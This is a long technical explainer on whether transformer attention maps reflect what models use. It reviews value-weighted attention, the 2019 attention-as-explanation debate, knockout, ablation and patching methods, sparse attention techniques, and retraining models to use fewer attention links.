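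1. The head read the token, which means that it gave the token a substantial attention weight.
2. What the head read changed the head's output.
3. That change altered the model's answer.

An attention map directly shows only how much weight a head gives each position. A position may hold information from elsewhere in the text, like the "a" that contained information about Zambia. Judging the effect on the head's output also requires the value vectors, and to judge the effect on the answer, one has to change something in the model or the text and check whether the answer changes.

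### From the weight to the head's output

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a name whose value vector has length 2. The comma contributes a vector of length 0.07 to the head's output, and the name contributes one of length 0.40. The name's contribution is almost six times as large, even though the comma gets most of the weight in the attention map.

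*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured value-weighted attention in BERT by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. The length was measured after the head's output matrix had transformed the vector, because the head's output is a weighted sum of these transformed vectors. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, separators, full stops and commas had large attention weights but contributed little to the output. For separators, the weight and the length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended more to separators tended to have shorter transformed vectors there. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

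In a typical BERT head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their average, so the correction makes little difference for most words. But in the head with the widest spread, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though their attention weights were about the same. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words through vector length, which attention maps can't show.

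The correction can also show that a faint cell is important. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that some tokens in trained transformers received little attention but had very long value vectors.

Value-weighted attention is a better first check than the raw weight, but it ignores direction, unlike Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer responds to.

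### The dispute of 2019

Researchers first argued about these gaps using small text classifiers. Most of the classifiers used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries information forward. A single attention layer then averaged the resulting word vectors, and the classifier predicted from that average. Each text therefore had one row of attention weights instead of hundreds of maps.

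Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the attention weights with the effect of removing each word and with the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to a word alters the prediction. For film reviews, attention and the gradient had a Kendall correlation of 0.37, so they ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation was only about 0.1. The correlation was higher in a simpler model where each word's vector depended only on that word (0.65 for the film reviews).

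In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace argued that different attention should lead to a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Both methods often left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", and moving the attention to "was" gave the same score. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When a record contained one of the few words that clearly indicate the disease, moving attention away from it changed the prediction.

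Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that attended to whole sentences, zeroing the largest weight had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, zeroing either one left the decision unchanged.

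Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranked importance well, removing the most attended items first should have required the fewest removals, but removing items in order of their gradients often required fewer. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

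Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied mainly to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that the alternative weights did not come from any model, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes attention. An average film review had 179 words and the output was a single number, so many different weightings were bound to produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

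In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with uniform attention weights in place of learned ones. This hardly lowered the F1 score on two news tasks (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934), so these tasks are unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions. They then trained complete adversarial models to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. The adversarial models did so, but their weights differed from the original's less than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts.

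To compare the usefulness of the weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights mark important words, they should help this network too. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
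| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contained information about which words matter, and in three of the four tasks the adversarial weights were much less useful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models can make the same predictions with different attention, so an attention map can't be the only possible explanation of a prediction. But Jain and Wallace's experiments don't show that the learned weights are arbitrary.

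### What carries over to language models

The success rates from 2019 are weak evidence about today's language models, which are built on multiple heads and attention between the tokens of a text. Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested models with either feature. The prediction in the classifiers depended directly on one set of weights, but in a language model the residual stream carries information past every head, and later layers can weaken or amplify a change. A language model also outputs probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so it should be harder to find different weights that leave them all unchanged.

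The likely cause of the mismatch does apply to transformers. In both studies, attention was a better guide when no earlier part of the model had combined information from different words, and transformers do this in every layer.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a mismatch between attention and effect on the output in a transformer trained on sequences from number theory. The model attended most to positions 11 and 13. When the researchers replaced the activations at each position, position 31 had the largest effect, although its weight in the head they list was below 0.01. Position 13 had the second-largest effect, and position 11 was not in the top ten.

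A map can also be faithful for one kind of input and not for another. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a detector of fake speech that attends to 13 layers of a speech model. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path and compared the rise in errors with the attention the layer had received. The correlation was 0.62 for recordings played back to the system and −0.28 for synthetic speech. With only 13 layers, −0.28 could easily be chance, so Won could not reliably tell from the attention which layers mattered for synthetic speech. The map hardly changed when Won recomputed it on resampled data (rank correlation 0.99), so reproducing a map is not evidence that it is faithful.

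### Changing the attention weights

To test whether the output depends on how a head distributes its attention, one can replace the head's computed attention map with another and let the model continue its computation. The replacement can be uniform attention, as when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT, or the map from a different text. A milder version adds a constant to some of the attention scores before the softmax.

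A change in the answer after editing an attention map is hard to attribute to one token, because raising one token's weight lowers the weight of others. If the answer doesn't change, other heads may have supplied the same information. Very unusual maps can also give later layers inputs unlike any in training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the token under study.

### Cutting a link

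To test a particular link, researchers stop one group of tokens from attending to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced this method as attention knockout:

1. Choose the query tokens, the key tokens and a window of neighbouring layers.
2. In those layers, set the score for each chosen pair to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head.
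3. Run the model and compare the probability of the original answer with its probability in the unaltered run.
4. Move the window through the layers and repeat.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". The experiment stopped the last token from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to collect information about the relation first and about the subject later.

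The method tests whether information travels directly between two positions in the chosen window of layers. If the cut has no effect, the information may have passed through a third token or moved in an earlier layer. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that the result depends on the prompt and the window. It reports effects relative to the model's original log probability, which can also mislead. A drop of 0.1 is a 100% change if the original value was −0.1, but only 5% if it was −2.

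A large effect doesn't prove that the link carried information either. If we cut the link to the comma in the earlier example before the softmax, the softmax divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.3. The weight on the name rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and its contribution rises from 0.40 to 1.33. The head's output changes a lot, although the comma had contributed only 0.07. Setting the comma's weight to zero after the softmax, without rescaling, would remove only that 0.07. Both versions are worth running when the key token is an attention sink.

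Researchers also need to show that cutting other links would not have the same effect. For this reason, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between named options, blocks several kinds of links in the same layers. These include the links from an option's marker to its own name, to its description and to the other options.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used stronger controls. In one of their questions, the options for a festival's feng shui speaker are a Chinese person, a Caucasian American or either. Each question had a second version, in which an unrelated identity replaced the one related to the topic (here, Chinese). They measured how much the related identity shifted the log odds from "either" towards choosing a person, and called the size of this shift the binding strength.

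In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the researchers selected the two or three heads whose attention best distinguished the two versions. Cutting the links from the related identity to the cultural item in these heads reduced the binding strength by 12% to 23.5%. Cutting the links from the other identity in the same heads increased it by 5% to 6%. The researchers repeated the main cut in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers of each model. The average change was close to zero, and none of the 400 sets had as large an effect as the selected heads.

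These controls make it very likely that the selected links mattered, but most of the effect remained after the cut. Mistral-7B had the largest reduction, yet the related identity still multiplied the odds of choosing a person by about 14, down from about 31. Floro and Benedetto also amplified the links' contribution to two or three times its normal size. This strengthened the binding in three of the models, but in Llama-3.1-8B, tripling the contribution reduced the binding to below its original level.

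### Replacing a head's output

Instead of changing where a head attends, researchers can change what it writes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, uses "ablation" for replacing an activation with zero or an average, and "patching" for replacing it with the value from another input. The three replacements answer different questions:

- **Zero** tests whether the answer depends on anything the head writes.
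- **The mean** over many texts tests whether the answer depends on what the head writes for this text in particular.
- **Another input's value** tests whether the head carries the difference between two texts. For example, the inspector could save a head's output for "The capital of Italy is" and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If "Rome" becomes more likely, the head carries information about the country.

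The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. Suppose a head raises the score of the correct answer by 2.0 on average and by 2.3 on the text under study. Replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 2.3, while replacing it with the mean lowers the score by only 0.3. The first figure would overstate the head's role in this answer. Patching can't detect anything that the two inputs have in common.

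Backup heads can make an important head look useless because they contribute little in a normal run but take over when another head stops working. Two heads that do the same job at the same time have a similar effect, since removing only one changes nothing, while removing both destroys the ability. Inspectors should therefore remove a head together with its suspected backups before concluding that the head doesn't matter.

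Setting a head's output to zero may also give later layers an input they never received in training. The model can then fail because that input is unfamiliar, even if it did not need the head's information. Replacing the output with its mean is usually less disruptive, though the mean can still be unusual for the text at hand. Removing random heads from the same layer gives an idea of how much damage to expect from disruption alone.

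### Deleting the text

The simplest test is to delete the attended words and run the model again. This shows whether the answer depends on those words by any route, and requires no access to the model's internals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this test to evaluate rankings of the earlier steps in a model's written reasoning. It removes the top-ranked steps, up to 20% of the total, and measures how far the log probability of a later step falls. The better the ranking, the steeper the fall. An inspector could test attention the same way, by ranking the steps by the attention they receive and comparing the fall with that from a random ranking.

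Deleting the attended text can't show which head passed on the information. It also shifts the positions of all later tokens and may leave an ungrammatical sentence, so replacing the words with others of the same length and type is often better. If the text states the same fact twice, deleting one statement may not change the output, even if the model used that statement.

Deleting the attended text and cutting the direct attention link to it can give different results. If deletion changes the answer but cutting the link does not, the information probably reached the output by another route. If cutting the link changes the answer but deletion does not, the cut may simply have disturbed the model, for example by rescaling the other attention weights.

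### A test that redirected attention

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) reports an experiment that changed attention in every head of several language models. Dangal and Shakya hypothesized that function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks) collect information from nearby words and pass it along the text. If attention to these tokens limits how well a model uses its context, increasing that attention should improve predictions.

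They added a constant to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. The constant ranged from 0.1 to 2. The texts were Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens, and each run used a different random seed. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Runs | Effect of more attention to function tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement, at best +0.33 |
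| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 at a distance of 10 tokens |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens and +1.73 at 25, but −1.53 at 40 |

For OPT, the gains at short distances and the losses at long ones nearly cancelled out. Even the gains are uncertain. The paper tested about 17 distances, so a cautious significance threshold would be 0.05/17, or about 0.003. The p-value at 15 tokens was 0.003, which is borderline, and the other two were well above the threshold. The paper doesn't define the quantity measured in these percentage points, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

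Dangal and Shakya checked that the attention had moved. With a constant of 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 1B (24%). These percentages are relative to very small weights, so they do not mean that 16% to 24% of all attention moved.

Even these increases are puzzlingly small. A constant of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 before the softmax rescales the row. If nothing else changed, an increase of only 16% would mean that function tokens already had about 84% of the attention. The figures may instead be averages over all tokens at that distance, since OPT's starting value of 0.0113 matches the all-token average in another of the paper's experiments. If so, the attention to function tokens probably rose by much more than 16%.

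Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without controlling it, and that function tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive. The experiment doesn't support such a sharp distinction, because other positions can obtain a vector's contents only by attending to it. Training had also tuned the attention weights already, so increasing them uniformly in every head might do nothing or cause harm even if the original attention was essential. Reducing attention to function tokens would have tested more directly whether the models need it.

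Another of their experiments placed four facts about invented names in a text and tested whether the model ranked the right name above the other three. They argue that the results contradict the idea that a steep decline of attention with distance makes retrieval worse. Their figures actually fit that idea:

| Model | Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
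|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |

Of the three models, the one whose attention fell least performed best. This is consistent with a connection between attention and performance but doesn't establish one, because the models also differ in size and training.

The scale of the study also limits its conclusions. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and both Llama results rest on two runs. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they confirmed the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The experiment shows that adding attention to function tokens everywhere is not a reliable way to improve small models, but it leaves open whether models use the attention that these tokens normally receive.

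### The case for head ablation

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that ablating heads gives stronger evidence because it compares the model with and without those heads. They cite Basile and colleagues, who found heads associated with toxic language by analysing the heads' outputs. Suppressing 32 of these heads reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did.

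Their argument is sound, but their history of the field is sometimes unreliable. They attribute a comparison of BERT heads to Serrano and Smith, who tested no multi-head models, and evidence from head ablation to Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose experiments used LSTM classifiers. The original papers are a safer source for the older results.

Besides backup heads and unusual activations, Kadem and Zheng list three other caveats about ablation. One head can have several functions, so ablation may show that a head is important without showing what it is important for. The ranking of heads can also change with the performance measure and the dataset. Finally, ablation mainly tests whether a head is necessary for a behaviour, not whether it is sufficient to produce it.

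Barez and colleagues propose scoring a chosen set of heads on necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Necessity is the share of performance that is lost when researchers ablate the chosen heads. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. Specificity is the effect on the behaviour of interest divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If ablation lowers performance by 20 points on the target task and on each of three unrelated tasks, specificity is 0.25. They recommend comparing the necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random sets of heads of the same size.

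These scores need a baseline for guessing. If accuracy on two-option questions falls from 80% to 50%, the necessity score is 0.375, although the model now does no better than guessing. The direction of the effect also matters, since removing some heads made StarCoder2 more accurate.

Ablating a head gives better evidence that it matters than its attention map does. But ablation removes everything the head writes, so it is weaker evidence that the pattern in the map explains why the head matters. A head with a clear link from a pronoun to a name might matter only because of some other link. Testing the pronoun-to-name link requires cutting only that link and leaving the rest of the head unchanged.

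### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that rests on an attention map:

1. **What does the claim say?** "The head attends to the name" needs only a map. "The model used the name" needs an intervention.
2. **Where does the map come from?** Look for the layer, the head, any averaging over heads, the number of texts and how the researchers chose them.
3. **What did the researchers remove or rescale?** They should report the share of attention on the first token and on any other columns they left out.
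4. **Could the design or distance alone explain the pattern?** Check the configuration file for attention windows. For claims about sentences or paragraphs, look for comparisons between tokens at the same distance.
5. **How much does the head write?** A large weight on a short value vector may contribute almost nothing.
6. **Does the intervention test the same thing as the claim?** Ablating a whole head doesn't test one link, and deleting a word doesn't test one head.
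7. **What happened in the control tests?** Good controls cut other links in the same layers or alter random heads of the same number.
8. **Did the intervention work as intended?** If the researchers redirected attention, they should show the weights before and after, at the distances where they measured the outcome.
9. **How large is the effect?** Look for the absolute change as well as the percentage, the part of the behaviour that remained, the number of runs and the number of comparisons.
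10. **If nothing changed, did the researchers look for other routes?** Backup heads, repeated facts and detours through other tokens can all hide a real effect.
11. **How far does the conclusion reach?** A result from one prompt format or one small model needs repeating on paraphrases and other models before it supports a general claim.

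## Simplifying the map by removing attention links

Cutting a single link tests only that link, and even a short text has too many to test one at a time. In a text of 64 tokens with a causal mask, each head has 2,080 possible links, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 300,000. Researchers can remove most of the links at once. If the model still gives the same output, they have fewer links left to inspect.

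Researchers can simplify an attention map by skipping most links while running the model with its weights unchanged, or by retraining the model to use fewer links. Retraining produces much simpler maps, but they are maps of a different model.

### Skipping links to save computation

Methods for skipping links began as a way to make models faster. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MInference 1.0*, worked with a version of Llama 3 that took 30 minutes to read a million-token prompt on one graphics processor. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the top 4,096 columns, about 3% of the total, accounted for 96.8% of all attention. The same columns accounted for only 83.7% in another prompt, so a method that skips links has to choose them again for each text.

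The general shape of a head's map changed much less between texts than the positions of the important tokens did. Jiang and colleagues therefore sorted heads into three patterns. In this sketch, a hash marks a link that the model computes:

```
A-shape     vertical-slash   block-sparse
#.......    #.......         #.......
##......    ##......         ##......
###.....    #.#.....         ..#.....
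#.##....    #.##....         ..##....
#..##...    #.#.#...         ##..#...
#...##..    ###..#..         ##..##..
#....##.    #.#...#.         ..##..#.
#.....##    #.##...#         ..##..##
```

An A-shaped head attends to the first tokens (an attention sink) and to a window of recent ones (a local band). A vertical-slash head attends to certain columns and diagonals. Block-sparse heads have the least predictable maps, but their larger weights still occur in clusters. MInference picks the columns and diagonals of a vertical-slash head separately for each text. *Don't Look Up (Every Token)*, an introduction to these methods from ICLR Blogposts, instead describes the vertical-slash pattern as attention to every nth token, which would be a fixed design.

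The method has three steps:

1. **Assign a pattern to each head.** Before the model goes into use, the software tries all three patterns on a reference text, with settings that need about the same amount of computation. Each head gets the pattern that changes its output least.
2. **Find the positions for each new text.** For a vertical-slash head, the software computes the attention of the last 64 query tokens only, adds up the weights in each column and along each diagonal, and keeps the largest sums. For a block-sparse head, it averages the queries and keys in blocks of 64 tokens and computes a small map of the blocks. A text of 128,000 tokens then has about 2 million pairs of blocks to compare instead of 8.2 billion pairs of tokens. An A-shaped head needs no search.
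3. **Compute attention in those regions only.**

Every head gets one of these three labels based on a single reference text, even if its attention is nearly uniform. "Block-sparse" therefore means only that blocks approximated the head's attention better than the other two patterns did on that text.

The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on InfiniteBench, a set of tests that average about 214,000 tokens in length. Key-value retrieval means looking up one entry in a long list.

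| Links computed | Average score | Key-value retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.2 | 14.4 |
| Three patterns, positions chosen for each text | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| Three patterns, fixed positions | 31.9 | 0.2 |
| Vertical-slash in every head | 37.1 | 5.0 |
| Block-sparse in every head | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| A-shape in every head | 23.8 | 0.8 |

Keeping only the columns and diagonals preserves most of the average score, but not the ability to look up an entry. On RULER, another set of long-text tests, skipping links at 128,000 tokens raised the Llama model's score from 72.2 to 77.6 but lowered Yi-9B's from 62.9 to 56.9. In all these tests, the models skipped links only while processing the prompt. The tokens they then generated could still attend to the whole text, so the scores don't show that the models could also skip links while generating.

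ICLR Blogposts reports that SeerAttention, a method with learned gates that choose blocks, often produces A-shapes, vertical-slash patterns and diagonals without being instructed to. This agreement with MInference is good evidence that the shapes are common in attention maps. It doesn't show how much information passes through them, because SeerAttention's gates learn by imitating the attention of an existing model. ICLR Blogposts nevertheless cites this agreement as confirmation that the patterns reflect the true flow of information.

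### Stream: skipping links for inspection

Rosser and colleagues adapted this kind of selection to produce maps for people to inspect. Their method, Stream, builds on an earlier speed-up technique called HiP attention and works as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is roughly a sentence.
2. For each block of queries, divide the text into k stretches. Cut every stretch in half, score each half by the largest query-key product in its first permitted block, and keep the best k halves. Repeat until each stretch is a single block.
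3. Do this for every head, but leave the first three layers complete, because their attention is more spread out and pruning them does more damage.
4. Run the model with the remaining links, and search for the smallest k at which it still produces two tokens in a row from its original output.

Repeated halving saves a lot of computation on long texts. A text of 100,000 tokens has 3,125 blocks, and if k is 4, each query block needs about ten rounds of eight scores instead of 3,125 scores. But the first block in each stretch represents the whole stretch, so an important block can drop out early if that first block looks irrelevant.

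Rosser and colleagues first applied Stream to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as it solved mathematics problems. Stream dropped 97% to 99% of the links in reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. They then used Gemma 3 1B to find a "needle", a short piece of information hidden in 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of other text. Stream dropped 90% to 96% of the links in this test, and the path to the needle was still visible in the pruned maps.

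These runs preserved two output tokens. Rosser and colleagues found that once two tokens matched, any larger k usually reproduced the whole output, so matching two tokens is a reasonable shortcut for short answers. It is a weak test for a long reasoning text, which could start with the same two tokens and then diverge.

Removing a high percentage of links can also leave a long list. At 10,000 tokens, dropping 98% of the permitted block pairs leaves about 1,000 block pairs per head, which cover about a million token pairs. Each remaining block pair shows only that some token in one block may attend to some token in the other.

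In the reasoning texts, Rosser and colleagues looked for "thought anchors", steps with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning. The blocks that received the most attention in the full maps still stood out after pruning. This adds little evidence that they matter, because Stream keeps the links with the highest scores, so peaks in attention would survive almost automatically. The highest peaks were at the problem statement and the final answer, which they attribute to attention sinks and the diagonal. Rosser and colleagues also identified different heads at different text lengths.

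A more useful experiment compared a successful run with a failed one on a text of 1,000 tokens. The model found the needle when each query block kept six key blocks, but not when each kept three. Removing the failed run's links from the successful run's map left two apparent routes from the needle to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and the other through the last few blocks.

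This comparison narrows the search less than it seems to. With 32 blocks, a limit of six leaves 177 of the 528 permitted pairs in each head, and a limit of three leaves 93. Raising the limit from three to six therefore added 84 pairs to every pruned head, whether or not they helped to find the needle. Adding one route at a time to the failed run would show which links restored the answer. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream, and they left the residual stream and the feed-forward parts out of their analysis.

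### Selection in texts of ten million tokens

Selection methods now work on much longer texts. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) groups keys by similarity instead of position, with about eight keys in each group. The method compares a query with the centre of each group, and the query then attends to the keys in the best-matching groups. In the main tests on very long texts, each query attended to up to 4,096 distant keys, the 512 most recent ones and the first four. In a text of 10 million tokens, that is about 0.05% of the keys.

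Kubicek and colleagues kept the original models' weights fixed and trained only the part that selects keys to imitate the models' attention. On Qwen-3.8-27B, their main version stayed within 5 points of full attention up to a million tokens. At 10 million, it scored 63.9 on RULER, compared with 59.9 for full attention, and the wait for the first output token fell from 76 minutes to about 8. On GLM-5.3-Flash, which has built-in key selection, it trailed the original by up to 8 points between 2 and 5 million tokens.

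The results at 10 million tokens call for some caution. Kubicek and colleagues used only 20 prompts per task beyond a million tokens, and they had to stretch Qwen's position encoding by a factor of 40 to reach 10 million, which may be why full attention performed poorly there.

They also tested a search tree over blocks of neighbouring keys, like the one in HiP attention. At a million tokens, it scored about 63 on RULER with both models, while a tree over their groups of similar keys scored 78 with Qwen and 88 with GLM. Stream uses the same kind of block search as HiP, so it may also miss important links in texts much longer than the 20,000 tokens that Rosser and colleagues tested.

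In Latent Sparse Attention, all query heads in a layer share one list of selected keys, so the list shows which keys the layer could read, but not which head read them. The number of links per query is a better measure of simplicity than the share of links skipped, which changes with the length of the text. If each query reads 4,612 keys, that is 4.6% of a text of 100,000 tokens but 0.05% of one of 10 million.

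Kubicek and colleagues also trained small models with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch, each with a different way of limiting attention. All the limited models read about 2,560 keys per query. The loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, hardly differed between them, but their scores on RULER at 128,000 tokens did:

| Attention | Loss | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.085 | 34.7 |
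| Groups of similar keys | 1.085 | 32.2 |
| Blocks found with a search tree | 1.100 | 14.6 |
| Blocks scored one by one | 1.117 | 19.2 |
| Sliding window | 1.154 | 3.0 |

The loss rose by only 0.015 while scores on long texts fell by 20 points. Most next tokens can be predicted from nearby text, so the few predictions that need a link to distant text have little effect on the average loss.

### Retraining a model to use fewer links

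Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models to use as few links as possible. Because softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, they added an on-off gate to every link. The probability that the gate between query token i and key token j is open is

P(open) = σ(q_i · k_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q_i · k_j))

A product of 4 gives a probability of 98%, and a product of −6 gives 0.25%. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero after the softmax, without changing the other weights. In the worked example at the start, "sleep" gave a weight of 0.38 to "Cats". The head writes 0.38 times the value vector of "Cats" if only that gate is open, and nothing if every gate is closed.

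Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of open links. Training makes this number as small as possible while keeping the loss below a chosen limit:

minimise Σ E[open links], subject to loss ≤ τ

The software automatically gives more weight to the penalty on links while the loss is below the limit τ, and more weight to accurate prediction when the loss exceeds it. Draye and colleagues also trained the new model to imitate the original's predictions, which made training more stable.

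They applied the method to two models:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Links per query token in each head | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. A rise of 0.02 in loss increases perplexity by about 2%, and a rise of 0.04 by about 4%, so the models lost a little accuracy. The last row is calculated for texts of the training length and counts only the links the causal mask permits. If the published percentages refer to the whole grid, the figures in that row double.

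The short training texts are a more serious limit, because a loss measured on 64 tokens can't reveal damage to a link that spans 1,000. Draye and colleagues ran a preliminary test with Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, keeping about 0.4% of the links. On two retrieval tasks, the sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a model retrained on the same texts without gates. This is encouraging, but both tasks require finding only a single hidden item, and a model could pass them after losing links that other tasks need.

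### What it means for a token to read nothing

With 0.22% of its links open, a GPT-2 head has about five links for 64 query tokens, so on average at least 59 of those tokens receive nothing through that head. Methods that keep a fixed number of keys per query can't produce such a map, because even one key per query would leave 64 links.

A token that receives no information through one head can still receive it through others. GPT-2's 144 heads have about 660 open links in total, or roughly ten for each query token. An empty row in a gated model's map means only that this head adds nothing at that position. An ordinary head can only approximate this, by attending to a sink.

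The gates largely removed the sink, as gated attention did in Sun and colleagues' models. The retrained GPT-2 attended to the first token mainly in its first three layers, and this attention was close to zero from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0). In the original GPT-2, it rose after the early layers and stayed high.

Removing links can also make a model's method visible. In a separate experiment, Draye and colleagues trained two small models from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on links and one without. Both got the examples right, but the ordinary model spread its attention over the whole input. In the sparse model's first layer, each answer digit attended to the digits being added to produce it. In the second layer, each answer digit attended to the carried digit only when there was a carry.

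### Smaller circuits

A circuit is a set of model parts that together produce a particular behaviour. To compare circuits in the original and retrained models, Draye and colleagues replaced each head or link separately and ranked them by the effect. They then kept just enough of the highest-ranked ones to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one.

On a copying task, GPT-2 received a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, and had to supply the missing letter. The retrained model needed 9 heads for this, compared with 61 for the original. Across all tasks, which included choosing the right name in a sentence and completing a program's documentation, the retrained models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

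The original model needs at most 61 heads to reach 90%. Ranking heads one at a time underrates heads that can replace each other, so a different selection might reach 90% with fewer. Even so, a simple search finds much smaller circuits in the retrained model than in the original.

The nine heads had clean diagonal lines, which Draye and colleagues identify as the pattern of induction heads. A positional head could produce the same lines on this prompt, as it could with the words "fig owl tin cup".

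Sparse maps also make it easier to trace how one feature influences another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features related to "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original. Tracing took minutes instead of hours because the software could skip every closed link.

### What removable links say about the original model

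If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove 95% of its attention links without retraining it, the remaining 5% are sufficient for that answer on that text, along with everything else they left in place. But these may not be the links that produced the answer in the full model. Suppose a text mentions a name twice, the link to each mention adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and the best wrong answer has 2 points. Either link is enough on its own, so a pruning method might keep only the link to the first mention, even though both contributed equally in the full model.

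Pruning also changes the weights of the links it keeps. Stream and MInference remove links before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow, as they do in attention knockout. The pruned model can therefore give the same answer as the full model with quite different head outputs.

A score that rises after pruning is also a sign that the removed links had an effect. Llama 3's score on RULER rose by 5.4 points after pruning, so some of its answers must have changed. The skipped links had presumably been adding distracting information, and anyone investigating why the full model made a mistake would need to see them.

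Retraining makes the simplified model differ more from the original. Draye and colleagues updated weights throughout GPT-2, and in OLMo they adjusted the feed-forward parts as well as the attention heads, so other parts of the model could take over work that the removed links had done. For two tasks, they compared GPT-2's most important heads before and after retraining and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. Individual links overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random.

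Even the overlap in heads is hard to judge without knowing how many heads Draye and colleagues compared. Two random selections of 10 heads out of 144 would share 7% of their heads on average, but two of 60 would share 42%. Draye and colleagues say that they did not aim to preserve the original circuits and that the retrained model reorganises its computation.

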